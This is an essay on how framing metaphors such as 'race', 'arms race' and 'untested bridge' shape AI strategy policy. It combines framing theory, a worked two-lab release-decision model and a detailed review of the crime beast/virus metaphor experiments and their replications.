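# How metaphors in AI strategy debates shape which policies seem reasonable

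## What a framing metaphor is and how it can carry a policy conclusion

Debates about artificial intelligence (AI) strategy concern how fast companies and governments should build more capable systems, whether competitors can agree to slow down, and what chance of disaster is worth running for what gain. People in these debates often use metaphors. They speak of a race between the United States and China, or of an arms race. They call for a Manhattan Project, after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, or for a moonshot, after the Apollo landings. Some compare AI researchers to climbers on a mountain, others to engineers who must finish a bridge before anyone drives over it.

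A framing metaphor organises a whole issue so that one account of the problem and one kind of remedy come to seem natural. Calling AI development a race makes slowing down seem unreasonable, while comparing an AI system to an untested bridge makes it seem reasonable to delay its release. *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* (2021), a short European Parliament briefing for legislators, warns that the usual metaphors for AI stress competition over cooperation, and that a strong metaphor makes it hard to discuss its subject in any other terms.

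### Source, target and entailment

A metaphor describes one thing, the target, in terms of another, the source, and people then apply what they know about the source to the target. When someone calls AI development a race, AI development is the target and a race is the source.

The usual starting point for the theory is *Metaphors we live by* (Lakoff and Johnson, 2003), first published in 1980, which argues that metaphor is primarily a matter of thought and action and only secondarily of words. Its main example is how English speakers talk about arguing. They call a claim indefensible, say a criticism is right on target, or shoot down every point. These expressions fit together because they draw on a single set of correspondences, which linguists call a mapping. The person who disagrees corresponds to an enemy, the opinion to a position on the ground, and the objection to an attack. The mapping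 also shows in how people behave when they argue. They plan strategies, abandon positions they cannot hold, and feel at the end that they have won or lost. Lakoff and Johnson ask the reader to imagine a culture that treats an argument as a dance, in which the participants are performers and the goal is a balanced, pleasing performance. We would probably not recognise what they were doing as arguing.

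Once the mapping is in place, people also draw the conclusions that follow from it, which are called the metaphor's entailments. Lakoff and Johnson illustrate them with "time is money". Money is a limited resource, and limited resources are valuable commodities, so anyone who thinks of time as money also thinks of it as scarce and valuable, and speaks of wasting or budgeting it. People who accept the metaphor accept these further claims without anyone having to argue for them.

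The race metaphor for AI has a similar entailment, that whoever slows down loses. The argument is that whoever slows down in a race loses, AI development is a race, and so a lab that slows down loses. This argument is valid, but its second premise is literally false. Read as a metaphor, the premise claims only that AI development resembles a race in some respects. The conclusion then follows only if one of those respects is that the slower party loses, which is the point in dispute.

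Every metaphor also hides something. People who treat an argument as a battle tend to forget that the other person is giving up time to try to reach mutual understanding. No metaphor fits its target completely, either. Time, for example, differs from money in that there are no time banks and nobody can get back an afternoon spent on something that failed. A mismatch is therefore a serious objection to a metaphor only when the conclusion depends on the part that doesn't fit.

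Lakoff and Johnson give a clear example of how a metaphor can lead to a policy. President Jimmy Carter declared the energy crisis of the 1970s "the moral equivalent of war". A war has an enemy, and cartoonists drew one in Arab headdress. A war also threatens national survival, so energy had to come first and the public had to make sacrifices. Lakoff and Johnson call the metaphor a "license for policy change". The energy analyst Amory Lovins offered a different metaphor, dividing the options into a "hard" path of fossil fuels and nuclear power and a "soft" path of renewable sources such as sun and wind. In his framing, the hard path led to political conflict and economic hardship. Lakoff and Johnson say Carter's metaphor prevailed because he was more powerful than Lovins, not because it fitted the energy supply better.

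*Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026), a study of metaphors in AI policy, reviews criticisms of the "master list", a catalogue of mappings that grew out of Lakoff and Johnson's work. Some critics think the list oversimplifies, some think it leans towards Western, English-speaking cultures, and others think it relies on intuition where it needs large samples of text and experiments. For policy, the complaint about intuition is the serious one. A list of expressions is good evidence of how people talk, but it takes an experiment to find out whether they would have decided differently under another metaphor. In experiments of this kind, psychologists described crime to some people as a beast and to others as a virus.

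Lakoff and Johnson also deny that there is any objective truth, but one can use their vocabulary without accepting this claim. The question of whether a rival company will release its system in four months has an answer, whatever metaphor people use to think about it.

### Analogies, models and frames

A historical analogy is similar to a metaphor, but it compares the present with a particular past event, as when a politician likens a concession to a hostile power to the Munich agreement of 1938. The event has dates and a documentary record, so a sceptic can ask whether the supposed lesson is true even of the original. The race metaphor has no such record, only rules that everybody knows. "Manhattan Project" falls between the two, since it names a real programme but a speaker may mean little more by it than "large, secret and fast". Having a record gives only limited protection against misuse.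 *Another Munich crisis?*, an essay in The Strategist on policymaking by analogy, argues that historical analogies typically appeal to people who are already reasoning towards a conclusion they want.

A formal model states its assumptions as rules or numbers and derives a result from them. It may be as wrong as a metaphor, but a reader can see which assumptions produced the result, change them, and see how the result changes. A metaphor leaves its assumptions unstated, so it helps to turn it into a model, even a crude one, before arguing about it.

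"Frame" is the broadest of these terms. The communication scholar Robert Entman (1993), in *Framing*, says that to frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, in a way that defines a problem, names its cause, passes a moral judgement and recommends a remedy. The Cold War frame in American foreign news did all four. The problem was a civil war, the cause was communist rebels, the judgement was that this was atheistic aggression, and the remedy was American support for the other side. A race frame for AI can do the same. The problem is that a rival may get there first, the cause is some obstacle at home, the judgement is that delay is a kind of negligence, and the remedy is to remove the obstacle.

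Entman considers what a frame leaves out as important as what it includes. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American leaders and the press disagreed vigorously about whether to attack Iraq soon or give sanctions more time. Hardly anyone proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so the public heard a real disagreement, but only about two options.

A frame can work without a metaphor. Entman's main evidence is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The cautious programme was chosen by 72% of people when they were told it would "save 200" people, but by 22% when they were told that under it "400 people will die". In both versions, the alternative was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that everybody would, so the expected number of survivors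 was always 200. Researchers call it equivalence framing when the wording changes but the facts stay the same.

In emphasis framing, a speaker stresses some facts or considerations over others. A politician might present homelessness as a wrong done to children or as a bill for emergency shelters, and both may be accurate. The encyclopedia entry *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) classes metaphorical frames as emphasis frames, which it reports make up about nine in ten of the frames tested in political experiments. The distinction between emphasis and equivalence framing can blur, because even logically equivalent wordings can convey different information. A speaker who says that two-thirds of voters back a policy, rather than that one-third oppose it, has probably revealed which side they are on.

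The distinction affects what a framing effect proves. A framing effect is a measurable change in judgement that comes from how someone presents an issue when the facts given are the same. People who change their choice when "200 saved" is reworded as "400 dead" have made some sort of mistake, since the facts haven't changed. But people who grow more hawkish on hearing AI described as an arms race may have made no mistake, if they took the phrase as news that a hostile rival exists and is arming. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016) argue in *The End of Framing as we Know it* that the effects found across the whole emphasis tradition may be plain persuasion by different content. They consider Entman's definition "too loose to have practical value" and want scholars to give up the unqualified term "framing" altogether.

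Druckman (2001) listed seven definitions of a frame, ranging from a story line that gives events their meaning to a decision-maker's conception of the available acts and outcomes. Stone finds similar confusion in the study of metaphor, where researchers tend to invent new categories for each set of texts, and proposes a common list. Starting from 685 metaphors in a database called MetaNet, and checking the result against 82 earlier studies of political language, Stone arrives at 49 "narrative frames". The war frame brings an opponent, high stakes, and an ending in victory or defeat. The race frame, a branch of the journey frame, stresses speed and a finish line, and leaves out the long-term consequences beyond it. The arms race frame combines the two. Stone grants that the race frame might also do good, since races have rules and competitors are supposed to follow them.

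The list provides useful terms for discussing metaphors but is not yet a way to measure them. Stone sorted the metaphors by hand and leaves for later whether a second person would sort them the same way. The paper suggests plausible effects of each frame on AI policy but does not test them. Its method section also labels argument the source and war the target, reversing the standard usage that Stone explains a few pages earlier.

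### Metaphors that set the problem

The first of Entman's four functions is defining a problem, and the planning theorist Donald Schön thought that most of the damage happened there. Schön (1993), in *Generative metaphor*, a chapter that first appeared in 1979, uses that term for carrying a perspective from one domain of experience to another, so that people see a situation in a new way. Many metaphors do not do this and only decorate a view the speaker already held. According to *Generative metaphor and policy-making*, an account of the chapter by the Union of International Associations (UIA), the sign of a generative metaphor is that what is wrong and what needs fixing both seem obvious.

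Schön's example is slum housing. Planners who see a slum as a blight or a disease will look for something like surgery and clear it, while those who see it as a natural community will look for ways to strengthen it. Both groups may be competent at solving the problem they have set themselves, but they have set different problems. Schön held that the essential difficulties of social policy lie more in setting problems than in solving them. While the metaphor stays tacit, it works as a kind of "spell". Someone who makes it explicit can begin to ask where it fits the housing in question and where it does not.

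Schön went further and argued that facts cannot settle a conflict between frames, because each side has already used its own metaphor to pick which facts are relevant. That may be right for a dispute about what a neighbourhood is for, but it seems too strong as a general rule. Two people who bring different metaphors to AI may still disagree about something specific, such as how a competitor will behave, and evidence can bear on that question once someone has stated it separately from the metaphors.

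### The two-lab case

A small invented example can show where the definite questions are. Two companies are building frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Lab A is ahead, but its newest system has failed a safety test. It can release the system now, with a 10% chance of catastrophe, or spend six months on a fix that cuts the chance to 2%. If it waits, its rival, which is four months behind, may release first, and the rival's system would also carry a 10% chance of catastrophe. These numbers are not estimates of the risk from any real system.

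Let a catastrophe cost 100, and assume that the first system released decides the outcome, so that later releases neither add to the danger nor reduce it. Releasing now then has an expected cost of 10% of 100, which is 10. The cost of waiting depends on the rival. If the rival waits too, Lab A releases its repaired system first and the expected cost is 2. If the rival does not wait, the world faces a 10% risk anyway, at a cost of 10, and Lab A has lost its lead besides. Call the cost of losing the lead L, on the same scale, and call the probability that the rival also waits r. Then

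cost of waiting = 2r + (1 − r)(10 + L)

Waiting is the better choice when this comes to less than 10. Multiplying out gives 10 + L − 8r − rL < 10, hence L < r(8 + L), and so

r > L / (8 + L)

The 8 is the expected harm that the fix removes, 10 minus 2. Lab A should wait if it is confident enough that the rival will wait, and the confidence it needs depends on how much it minds losing the lead.

| Cost of losing the lead (L) | Waiting is better when r is above | Cost of waiting if r = 0.6 | Cost of releasing now |
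| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.20 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 8.4 | 10 |
| 40 | 0.83 | 21.2 | 10 |

If L is zero, any chance that the rival will hold back is enough reason to wait. As L grows, the probability needed to justify waiting approaches 1, so a lab that thinks coming second would ruin it will release the flawed system unless it is almost certain that its rival will hold back.

Now suppose two advisers agree on every figure in the story and on an r of 0.6. One thinks of AI as a race with a single prize and sets L at 40. The other thinks of it as bridge-building, where few people care which firm opened its bridge first, and sets L at 2. They will confidently give opposite advice, though neither has investigated the consequences of being second, such as how quickly customers would switch or whether a lead of a few months has any military value. Each adviser took the value of L from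 a metaphor, which also led them to assume, without noticing, who would bear that loss. A catastrophe would harm everyone, while losing the lead might harm only one company's shareholders.

A metaphor can also influence the estimate of r. People who picture an arms race expect the other side to match every move, while people who picture climbers on one rope expect it to stop when they stop. With L at 8, an adviser who puts r at 0.3 estimates the loss from waiting at 13.2 and recommends release, while one who puts r at 0.7 estimates it at 6.8 and recommends waiting. Evidence about r would instead include what the rival has promised in public, what it did on earlier occasions, and whether Lab A could detect cheating.

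The formula sets no limit on risk, so it picks the less bad of two options even when both are dreadful. Many people would also want a ceiling, and the field a metaphor comes from often supplies one. Mountaineers accept dangers for themselves that a bridge engineer would never impose on drivers. If the ceiling is 5% for any system it releases, Lab A may not release now, whatever L is. If the ceiling is 1%, the repaired system fails too, so Lab A would need another option. A ceiling could instead apply to the danger to the whole world. With r at 0.6, waiting leaves a total risk of 5.2% because the rival may still release, which would exceed a 5% limit even if Lab A kept its own system well under it.

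A metaphor can also limit which options people consider. *Metaphors for AI*, an overview on the blog Making Science Public, quotes Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of science policy, responding to a headline in which the head of the AI company Anthropic warned that AI could be on a dangerous path without guardrails. "Shouldn't we move to a different path?" Stilgoe asked. Guardrails are a remedy for a traveller who is staying on the road. The two-lab case also leaves out an option. It lets Lab A choose only between releasing and waiting, and treats r as a fact about the rival that Lab A can only guess at, though Lab A might try to change it. Suppose that L is 8 and r is 0.4. Waiting costs 11.6, and Lab A should release. If an agreement with the rival raised r to 0.7, waiting would cost 6.8, and Lab A should wait. Someone who thinks of the two labs as runners is unlikely to propose an agreement, since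 runners do not negotiate their pace. Whether the labs could make such an agreement hold depends on what each could verify about the other.

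## What experiments show about metaphors and policy choices

The two advisers in the two-lab case gave opposite advice because each took a number from a metaphor, but they are invented, and real people may be harder to sway. Psychologists have tested this most thoroughly in experiments that described crime as a beast or a virus. The first team found a striking effect, but a second team found none, and they disagreed about why.

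### Crime as a beast or a virus

*Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) reports five experiments about crime in a fictional city called Addison. The researchers first asked 28 people how a city should deal with a literal virus or a literal wild beast. Everyone who imagined the virus wanted to trace its source and stop it spreading, for example through a vaccine or public education. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it. If people reason about crime as they would about the thing it is compared to, readers who see crime described as a beast should want more police and harsher sentences, and readers who see it described as a virus should want to treat causes such as poverty and bad schools.

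In the first experiment, 485 students at two Californian universities read a short report about crime in the city of Addison. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood, and the other half that it was "a virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. The rest of the report was identical and consisted mostly of figures showing that crime and murder had risen over three years. The students then wrote down what Addison should do. Two coders, who did not know which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement and social reform. Both groups favoured enforcement, but 74% of the students who read the beast version proposed it, compared with 56% of those who read the virus version.

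In the second experiment, the two texts differed by only one word, with crime called either "a beast" or "a virus" ravaging the city. Among 253 Americans recruited online, 71% of those who read "beast" and 54% of those who read "virus" proposed enforcement. In almost a third of all the answers, people proposed only more police, which is ambiguous because police officers also deter crime and work with young people. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had therefore asked everyone what a police officer's role in Addison was. When they used those replies to reclassify the ambiguous answers, the gap widened to 59% for "beast" and 37% for "virus".

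To test whether the word "beast" makes people think of hunting and cages even when it doesn't describe crime, the psychologists asked a new group to write down a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read the report with the metaphor removed. The gap vanished, with 64% of the beast group and 65% of the virus group proposing enforcement. The metaphor also had no detectable effect when it came in the last sentence of the report instead of the first. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that a metaphor works by affecting how people interpret what they read after it. The report contains phrases such as "defense systems have weakened" and "regain its strength", which could describe either an illness or an animal attack, so readers interpret them according to which one they already have in mind.

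The fourth experiment gives the strongest reason to doubt that further research will correct a bad metaphor. Participants chose one thing to investigate before giving advice: schools and youth programmes, the economy, the police, or the prisons. Of those who had read crime described as a beast, 40% chose the police or the prisons, against 22% of those who had read it described as a virus. The metaphor had affected which evidence they would collect. An adviser who thinks of AI as a race might similarly investigate how fast the rival is moving and never ask how harmful coming second would be.

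When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, only 3% to 15% of participants named the metaphor, depending on the experiment. Most named the crime statistics, which were the same for everyone. The results did not change when Thibodeau and Boroditsky excluded those who had named the metaphor.

Some participants may have noticed the metaphor but cited statistics to seem rational. A follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013), tested whether people remembered the metaphor by asking them to fill in the missing word in "Crime is a _____ ravaging the city of Addison". Just under half could. Those who remembered the metaphor chose a policy that matched it 54% of the time, and those who had forgotten it did so 56% of the time. People evidently do not need to remember a metaphor to be influenced by it. It is harder to say whether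 they noticed it while reading, since people can notice a word and forget it a few minutes later.

The follow-up also came closer to how people make policy decisions, because participants chose from a list of four or five measures instead of proposing their own. Across three experiments with 939 people, 42% of participants who read the beast metaphor put an enforcement measure first, against 31% of those who read the virus metaphor. That 11-point gap was smaller than the earlier one of about 17 points. The contents of the list mattered more than the metaphor. Overall support for enforcement was 19% in one experiment and 76% in another, and much of the difference came from adding a neighbourhood watch programme, which the psychologists had classed as enforcement.

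In a separate test, 226 people learned that one city official called crime a beast and another called it a virus, then guessed which programme each official supported. They guessed that the beast official supported an enforcement programme 87% of the time, and that the virus official did 40% of the time. This 47-point gap is about four times the gap in people's own choices. People can see quite well what policy a metaphor suggests, but most do not adopt the policy for that reason.

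The metaphor's effect varied by party. Democrats were 12 points and independents 13 points more likely to choose enforcement after reading about a beast than after reading about a virus, while Republicans were 3 points less likely. Thibodeau and Boroditsky doubted that Republicans are immune to framing in general. Other researchers had found that Republicans were much more willing to support a carbon charge when it was called an "offset" instead of a "tax", while Democrats supported it under either name. On this view, people resist framing on issues where they have already made up their minds.

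### A failed replication and a disputed answer

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, tried to fix three weaknesses in this design. They argued that the one-word experiment did not depend on one word, because phrases about weakened defences and lost strength also supported both metaphors. There was no version without a metaphor, so the experiment could not show whether the beast moved readers towards enforcement or the virus moved them away from it. Participants also had not been asked for their views before they read the report. Steen and colleagues added a plain version, "Crime is a problem", and wrote texts without the supporting phrases, describing Addison five years ago as "secure" instead of "in good shape", for example. In two of their four experiments, they asked for policy preferences both before and after reading.

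They found no framing effect in any of the four experiments. The first three had 253 Dutch participants, then 259 and 252 Americans. They calculated that samples of this size would almost certainly detect a medium-sized effect but would usually miss a small one, which required at least 967 people. The fourth experiment had 1,026 participants and also found no effect. Among participants in that experiment who read the original text, 52% of those given the beast metaphor ranked an enforcement measure first, compared with 58% of those given the virus metaphor and 56% of those who read "problem". If anything, the difference was in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

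Steen and colleagues found that people favoured enforcement more after reading a report about rising crime, but the choice of metaphor in the report had no measurable effect. They counted how many of each person's two favourite measures were enforcement measures. After reading, the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 among the Dutch participants and from 0.75 to 1.15 among the Americans.

A year later, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) argued in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that the neighbourhood watch option had changed its meaning. In 2011, 35 people had rated it 59 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement). In 2014, 242 people rated it 37, while ratings of the other four measures stayed about the same. Choosing neighbourhood watch in 2014 therefore meant choosing something closer to reform, but Steen and colleagues had followed the older classification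 and counted that choice as enforcement.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky recounted the relevant responses from Steen and colleagues' fourth experiment on the new basis and added 526 participants. In the combined sample of 876, 34.0% of beast readers chose enforcement, against 29.6% of virus readers. The gap is in the expected direction, but it is only about a quarter of the original one, and its statistical significance depends on the analysis. It was significant in a regression that adjusted for traits such as sex, age and party, with an automatic procedure choosing which traits to include. In a plain comparison of the two percentages, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six.

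The gap also depends heavily on neighbourhood watch, the disputed option. Virus readers chose it much more often than beast readers (32% to 20%), but they chose the two plain reform measures, schools and the economy, less often (39% to 46%). The second result fits poorly with the theory that the virus metaphor directs people to the underlying causes of crime.

The best evidence in the reply is a new experiment that leaves the option out. Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and better schools with after-school programmes. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of those who read the beast metaphor and 53.4% of those who read the virus metaphor. Even this result is borderline. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value, the probability of getting a difference at least that large if there were no real effect, is below 0.05. The reported p-value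 was 0.039, but it comes from testing whether the share of answers that matched the metaphor, 54.4%, was more than half. Comparing the two groups directly gives a p-value of about 0.08.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky also objected to "Crime is a problem" as a neutral control. When they asked 248 people to rate the wordings, "problem" made crime sound much less severe than "beast" or "virus" did, and "horrific problem" matched them for severity but sounded far more conventional. Removing a metaphor leaves a different text, which may have effects of its own. The criticism is fair, and it means we don't know which of the two metaphors influences people's answers. But it cannot explain why Steen and colleagues found no difference between the beast and the virus, because comparing the two metaphors doesn't require a control.

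In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) repeated the original experiment, with its open question, on 115 people, mostly students. They call the outcome a successful replication, which seems generous. They left out the quarter of answers that gave equal weight to reform and enforcement, so the main result rests on 85 people. Its p-value of 0.034 comes from a test that counts only differences in the predicted direction, and the result is not significant when they treat the mixed answers as the original study did. Whether the text said that crime "is" a virus or "is like" a virus made no difference.

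### How many people change their answer

The table gives the share of readers who chose enforcement in each of the main experiments. The fifth row includes the 350 people counted in the fourth row.

| Experiment | People | Beast readers | Virus readers | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, metaphor repeated | 455 | 74% | 56% | 18 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, one word | 246 | 71% | 54% | 17 |
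| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013, choice from a list | 939 | 42% | 31% | 11 |
| Steen and colleagues, 2014, fourth experiment, original text | 350 | 52% | 58% | −6 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, recount with new data | 876 | 34% | 30% | 4 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, two options | 521 | 61% | 53% | 8 |

Psychologists often express such results as an effect size called Cohen's w, for which 0.1 is conventionally small and 0.3 medium. When the two groups are the same size and opinion is fairly evenly divided, w roughly equals the gap between the groups as a fraction, so a 17-percentage-point gap gives a w of about 0.17. Every gap in the table is well below the medium effect that Christmann and Göhring assumed when choosing their sample size.

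The two-option experiment has the cleanest design, so its 8-point effect is a reasonable working figure, though the true value could be close to zero. At that figure, if 61 of 100 people choose patrols after reading that crime is a beast, about 53 of the same 100 would have chosen patrols after reading that crime is a virus. The net change is about 8 people in 100, though a few may move the opposite way and cancel out others. The decision would have been the same, because patrols had a majority under both metaphors.

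The evidence no longer supports the claim that drew most attention in 2011, that a metaphor could shift opinion more than party does. That year, Thibodeau and Boroditsky found shifts of 18 to 22 points from the metaphor and a difference of 8 points between Republicans and everyone else. But in the two-option experiment, 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats preferred patrols, a gap nearly three times as large as the one between beast and virus readers. By 2015, Thibodeau and Boroditsky had revised their own estimates to 5 to 7 points for the metaphor and 10 to 20 points for the difference between Republicans and others.

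They add that they changed only one word, whereas speakers outside the laboratory repeat and extend their metaphors, which may produce larger shifts. This is plausible, and their results fit it loosely, since the experiment with the largest gap in the table repeated the metaphor. But that experiment also used students and an open question, so the repetition may not explain the larger gap.

### Wars and races against a problem

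Beast and virus metaphors are fairly different from the language of AI strategy. The experiments closest to that language concern climate change and COVID-19, which politicians often describe as enemies to fight.

Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017), in *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, compared the effects of war and race metaphors. According to The Conversation, 3,000 Americans read a short fictional news article online that described efforts to cut carbon emissions as a war against climate change, a race against it, or the issue of climate change. Readers of the war version saw more urgency and risk than readers of the race version, and were more willing to save energy and other resources. Readers of the plain version tended to fall in between. Whether the article stressed near or distant goals made no difference. A race metaphor therefore does not automatically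 make an issue seem more pressing, and here it seems to have made climate change seem less pressing than the plain version did.

War metaphors may also affect feelings more easily than policy views. Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz (2025), in *The climate battle in America*, described climate change as a war to 63 liberals and 63 conservatives. The metaphor frightened both groups, especially Republicans, and made neither angry, but attitudes to climate action changed mainly among Democrats. The details are uncertain with so few participants, but the result suggests that more alarm does not necessarily mean more support for a policy.

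The COVID-19 pandemic supplied a harder test, because war language was widespread and critics feared it would make citizens accept authoritarian measures. President Emmanuel Macron told the French six times in one speech that they were at war, and the Italian prime minister spoke of people fighting in the trenches of the hospitals. Panzeri, Di Paola and Domaneschi (2021), in *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?*, tested this with 202 Italians in June 2020, just after a strict national lockdown. Participants read six short texts about matters such as vaccine distribution, a contact-tracing app and false news. Each text had one version with four to six military expressions and another with none. After each text, participants chose three statements from a list of six. Three of the six suited a wartime outlook, such as accepting a temporary suspension of personal liberties or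 letting the government decide without the opposition.

Someone who always chose the warlike statements would have scored 18. The average was 3.37 for those who had read the military version and 3.04 for the others, and the difference was not significant. Panzeri and colleagues conclude that the metaphor has no effect by default, but their study was too small to rule out a small effect. Individual scores typically vary by a little over 2 points, so reliably detecting a difference of 0.33 would take roughly 700 people in each group, and the study had about 100. It does rule out the dramatic change of attitude that some critics feared, at least from reading six short texts.

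Among those who had read the military version, people further to the right chose more of the warlike statements, and so did people who relied on social media and independent news channels. Neither pattern was significant among readers of the plain version. Panzeri and colleagues treat these results as exploratory because they had not firmly predicted which traits would matter. The political pattern is the opposite of the one for crime, where American conservatives were the ones who did not respond to the metaphor. The two patterns could both be explained if a metaphor has most effect on people who find its conclusion acceptable but have not yet settled on it. In that case, talk of an arms race would mainly harden the views of those who already distrust the rival, though none of these experiments tested that.

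The same metaphor can also have opposite effects when applied to different topics. Framing climate change as a war made people more willing to act. But Panzeri and colleagues cite experiments by Hauser and Schwarz in which framing cancer as a war made healthy people more fatalistic and less willing to take some preventive steps. Prevention often means refraining from something, which the idea of a battle does little to encourage. To predict a metaphor's effect, we need to consider what it implies about the particular choice, not just whether it is warlike.

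In all of these experiments, the opponent is a problem rather than a rival. In the race against climate change, as Gaele and colleagues describe it, climate change is the adversary, so all countries are on the same side and a country that speeds up helps the others. In the usual race metaphor for AI, the opponent is another company or state, which can speed up in response or agree to slow down. The climate race has no L or r, because there is no rival who could take the lead or whose restraint has to be estimated. Flusberg and colleagues' results therefore don't show that calling AI a race makes people calmer about it. An experiment relevant to the two-lab case would describe a competitor to people as another runner, an armed enemy or a fellow climber, and then ask them how likely the competitor is to wait.

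### Metaphors without metaphorical words

Single experiments with small effects are unreliable, so it helps to combine them in a meta-analysis, which averages their results and gives more weight to the more precise studies. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, combined 91 studies of political messages with 34,783 participants. They also looked for dissertations and conference papers, because studies that find no effect are less likely to appear in journals, which inflates averages. On average, metaphorical frames shifted beliefs and attitudes in the intended direction more than non-metaphorical ones did.

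Brugman and colleagues mainly studied two ways of conveying a metaphor. Metaphorical words use the metaphor's vocabulary, as when a writer describes the euro crisis with words like "casualties" and "under fire". Metaphorical concepts organise a message around the metaphor's logic, with or without its words. For example, a news report that covers only which candidate is ahead in the polls, and by how much, treats an election as a race even if the word "race" never appears. Brugman and colleagues found that metaphorical concepts had the larger effect.

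That is what one would expect if content accounts for most of the persuasion. Replacing "virus" with "beast" leaves the facts unchanged, while a report on poll standings gives readers different facts from a report on the candidates' tax plans. Part of the larger effect may therefore be the ordinary persuasion by content that Cacciatore and colleagues wanted to separate from framing. The larger effect also means that policing vocabulary will not achieve much. A briefing that reports nothing about a rival lab except how many months behind it is presents AI development as a race without using the word, and probably influences readers more than the word would.

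The distinction between metaphorical expressions and the ideas behind them also affects what researchers find in speeches. Brugman and colleagues describe a study of how Barack Obama and George W. Bush used the metaphor of government as a nurturing parent. When researchers counted metaphorical expressions, the two presidents used it about equally. When they counted statements of its general ideas, such as people helping each other, Obama used it more. Anyone who measures how common the AI race metaphor is by searching for "race" will likewise miss statements that express the idea without the word.

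The metaphors that experimenters test also differ from those that politicians use. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, compares research that interprets political texts with research that measures how people respond. The metaphors in the studies of political texts are typically more negative and more extreme, and more often come from real events. The experiments may therefore understate the effects of the harshest political language. But the scholars who study that language mostly infer its effects from the text, and the Addison dispute shows how uncertain such effects can be even when somebody measures them.

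Framing in general has been studied more than metaphor. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 political experiments and found that framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Framing effects were also small in the more realistic experiments, in which people met competing frames. This second finding matters more for AI strategy, where one colleague may compare AI development to a race and another to an untested bridge. If competing metaphors largely cancel out, metaphors are mainly a danger where everyone uses the same one.

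Almost no experiment reproduces an office where everyone calls AI a race. Most participants in the crime studies were students or online workers who spent about five minutes on a city they had never heard of, and survey experiments about AI policy have much the same limitation. An official who has spent years in such an office has heard the metaphor thousands of times, and has chosen what to read and whom to consult with it in mind. The fourth Addison experiment suggests that this could strengthen the metaphor's effect, because participants looked for information that suited their metaphor. But an official also knows far more about AI than the participants knew about Addison, and may have had firm views before hearing the metaphor, as the Republicans apparently did on crime. That could weaken the effect, and five-minute experiments cannot show which difference matters more.

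## AI development as a race

In July 2025 the White House published its AI plan, *Winning the Race*. Its opening compares the competition over AI to the space race and names global dominance as the goal. In September 2026 President Donald Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins", using his administration's new name for all AI (Sinha, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, 2026). He added that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and that he would not "stifle growth" of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026). Leaders of more than 20 countries had just urged binding safety measures for advanced AI. Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports.

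Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguish the danger of talking about a race from the dangers of running one and of somebody winning it. They argue that the talk alone can do harm, because governments that believe they are in a race may neglect safety and stop cooperating with their rivals, and so start a real race.

Companies can also race when their situation doesn't reward speed. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines champions playing fierce chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Playing chess is a bad way to win anything there. Similarly, the fact that many companies are building AI very fast doesn't show that going fast is the best strategy, even for a company that cares only about itself.

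### How far the resemblance goes

A race has one track, a finish line, a ranking, a prize for the winner, and a rule that the fastest deserves to win. AI development fits some of these features much better than others.

AI development does have rankings, as a race does, since developers run their models on the same tests and publish the scores. But a country can lead in many different areas. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, lists a dozen, including cyber defence, robotics and manufacturing. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematical problem while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Even in a narrower comparison, the size of the lead depends on what is measured. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American lead over China at a few months in research, but at about nine to one in compute, the computing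 power that trains and runs AI systems.

The finish line is the most important part of the race metaphor, because without one nobody can win for good. AI development usually has none in sight. A company may release the best model in September and lose first place in October, and the competition continues. The most plausible finish line is the point at which AI systems do most AI research themselves. Each generation could then speed up the next, and a small lead might grow until nobody could close it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, thinks this acceleration began around the summer of 2026 (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). But acceleration need not create a lead that nobody can close, and whether it will is a forecast. The White House plan does not depend on such a point. It claims that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards,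 but a country can lose that position much as a company loses market share.

AI development also differs from a footrace in that several companies can earn money at once. An AI accident can harm people who never entered the competition, whereas runners don't endanger the crowd by running faster. For these reasons Grace prefers to picture several cities, each hauling a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can get one. The horses may hold treasure or soldiers, so seeing another city pull one in is a poor reason to want the biggest.

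Going faster doesn't always help, even in a real race. Parrack points out that runners pace themselves over a long distance, and suggests that AI labs might finish sooner if they had fewer accidents to recover from.

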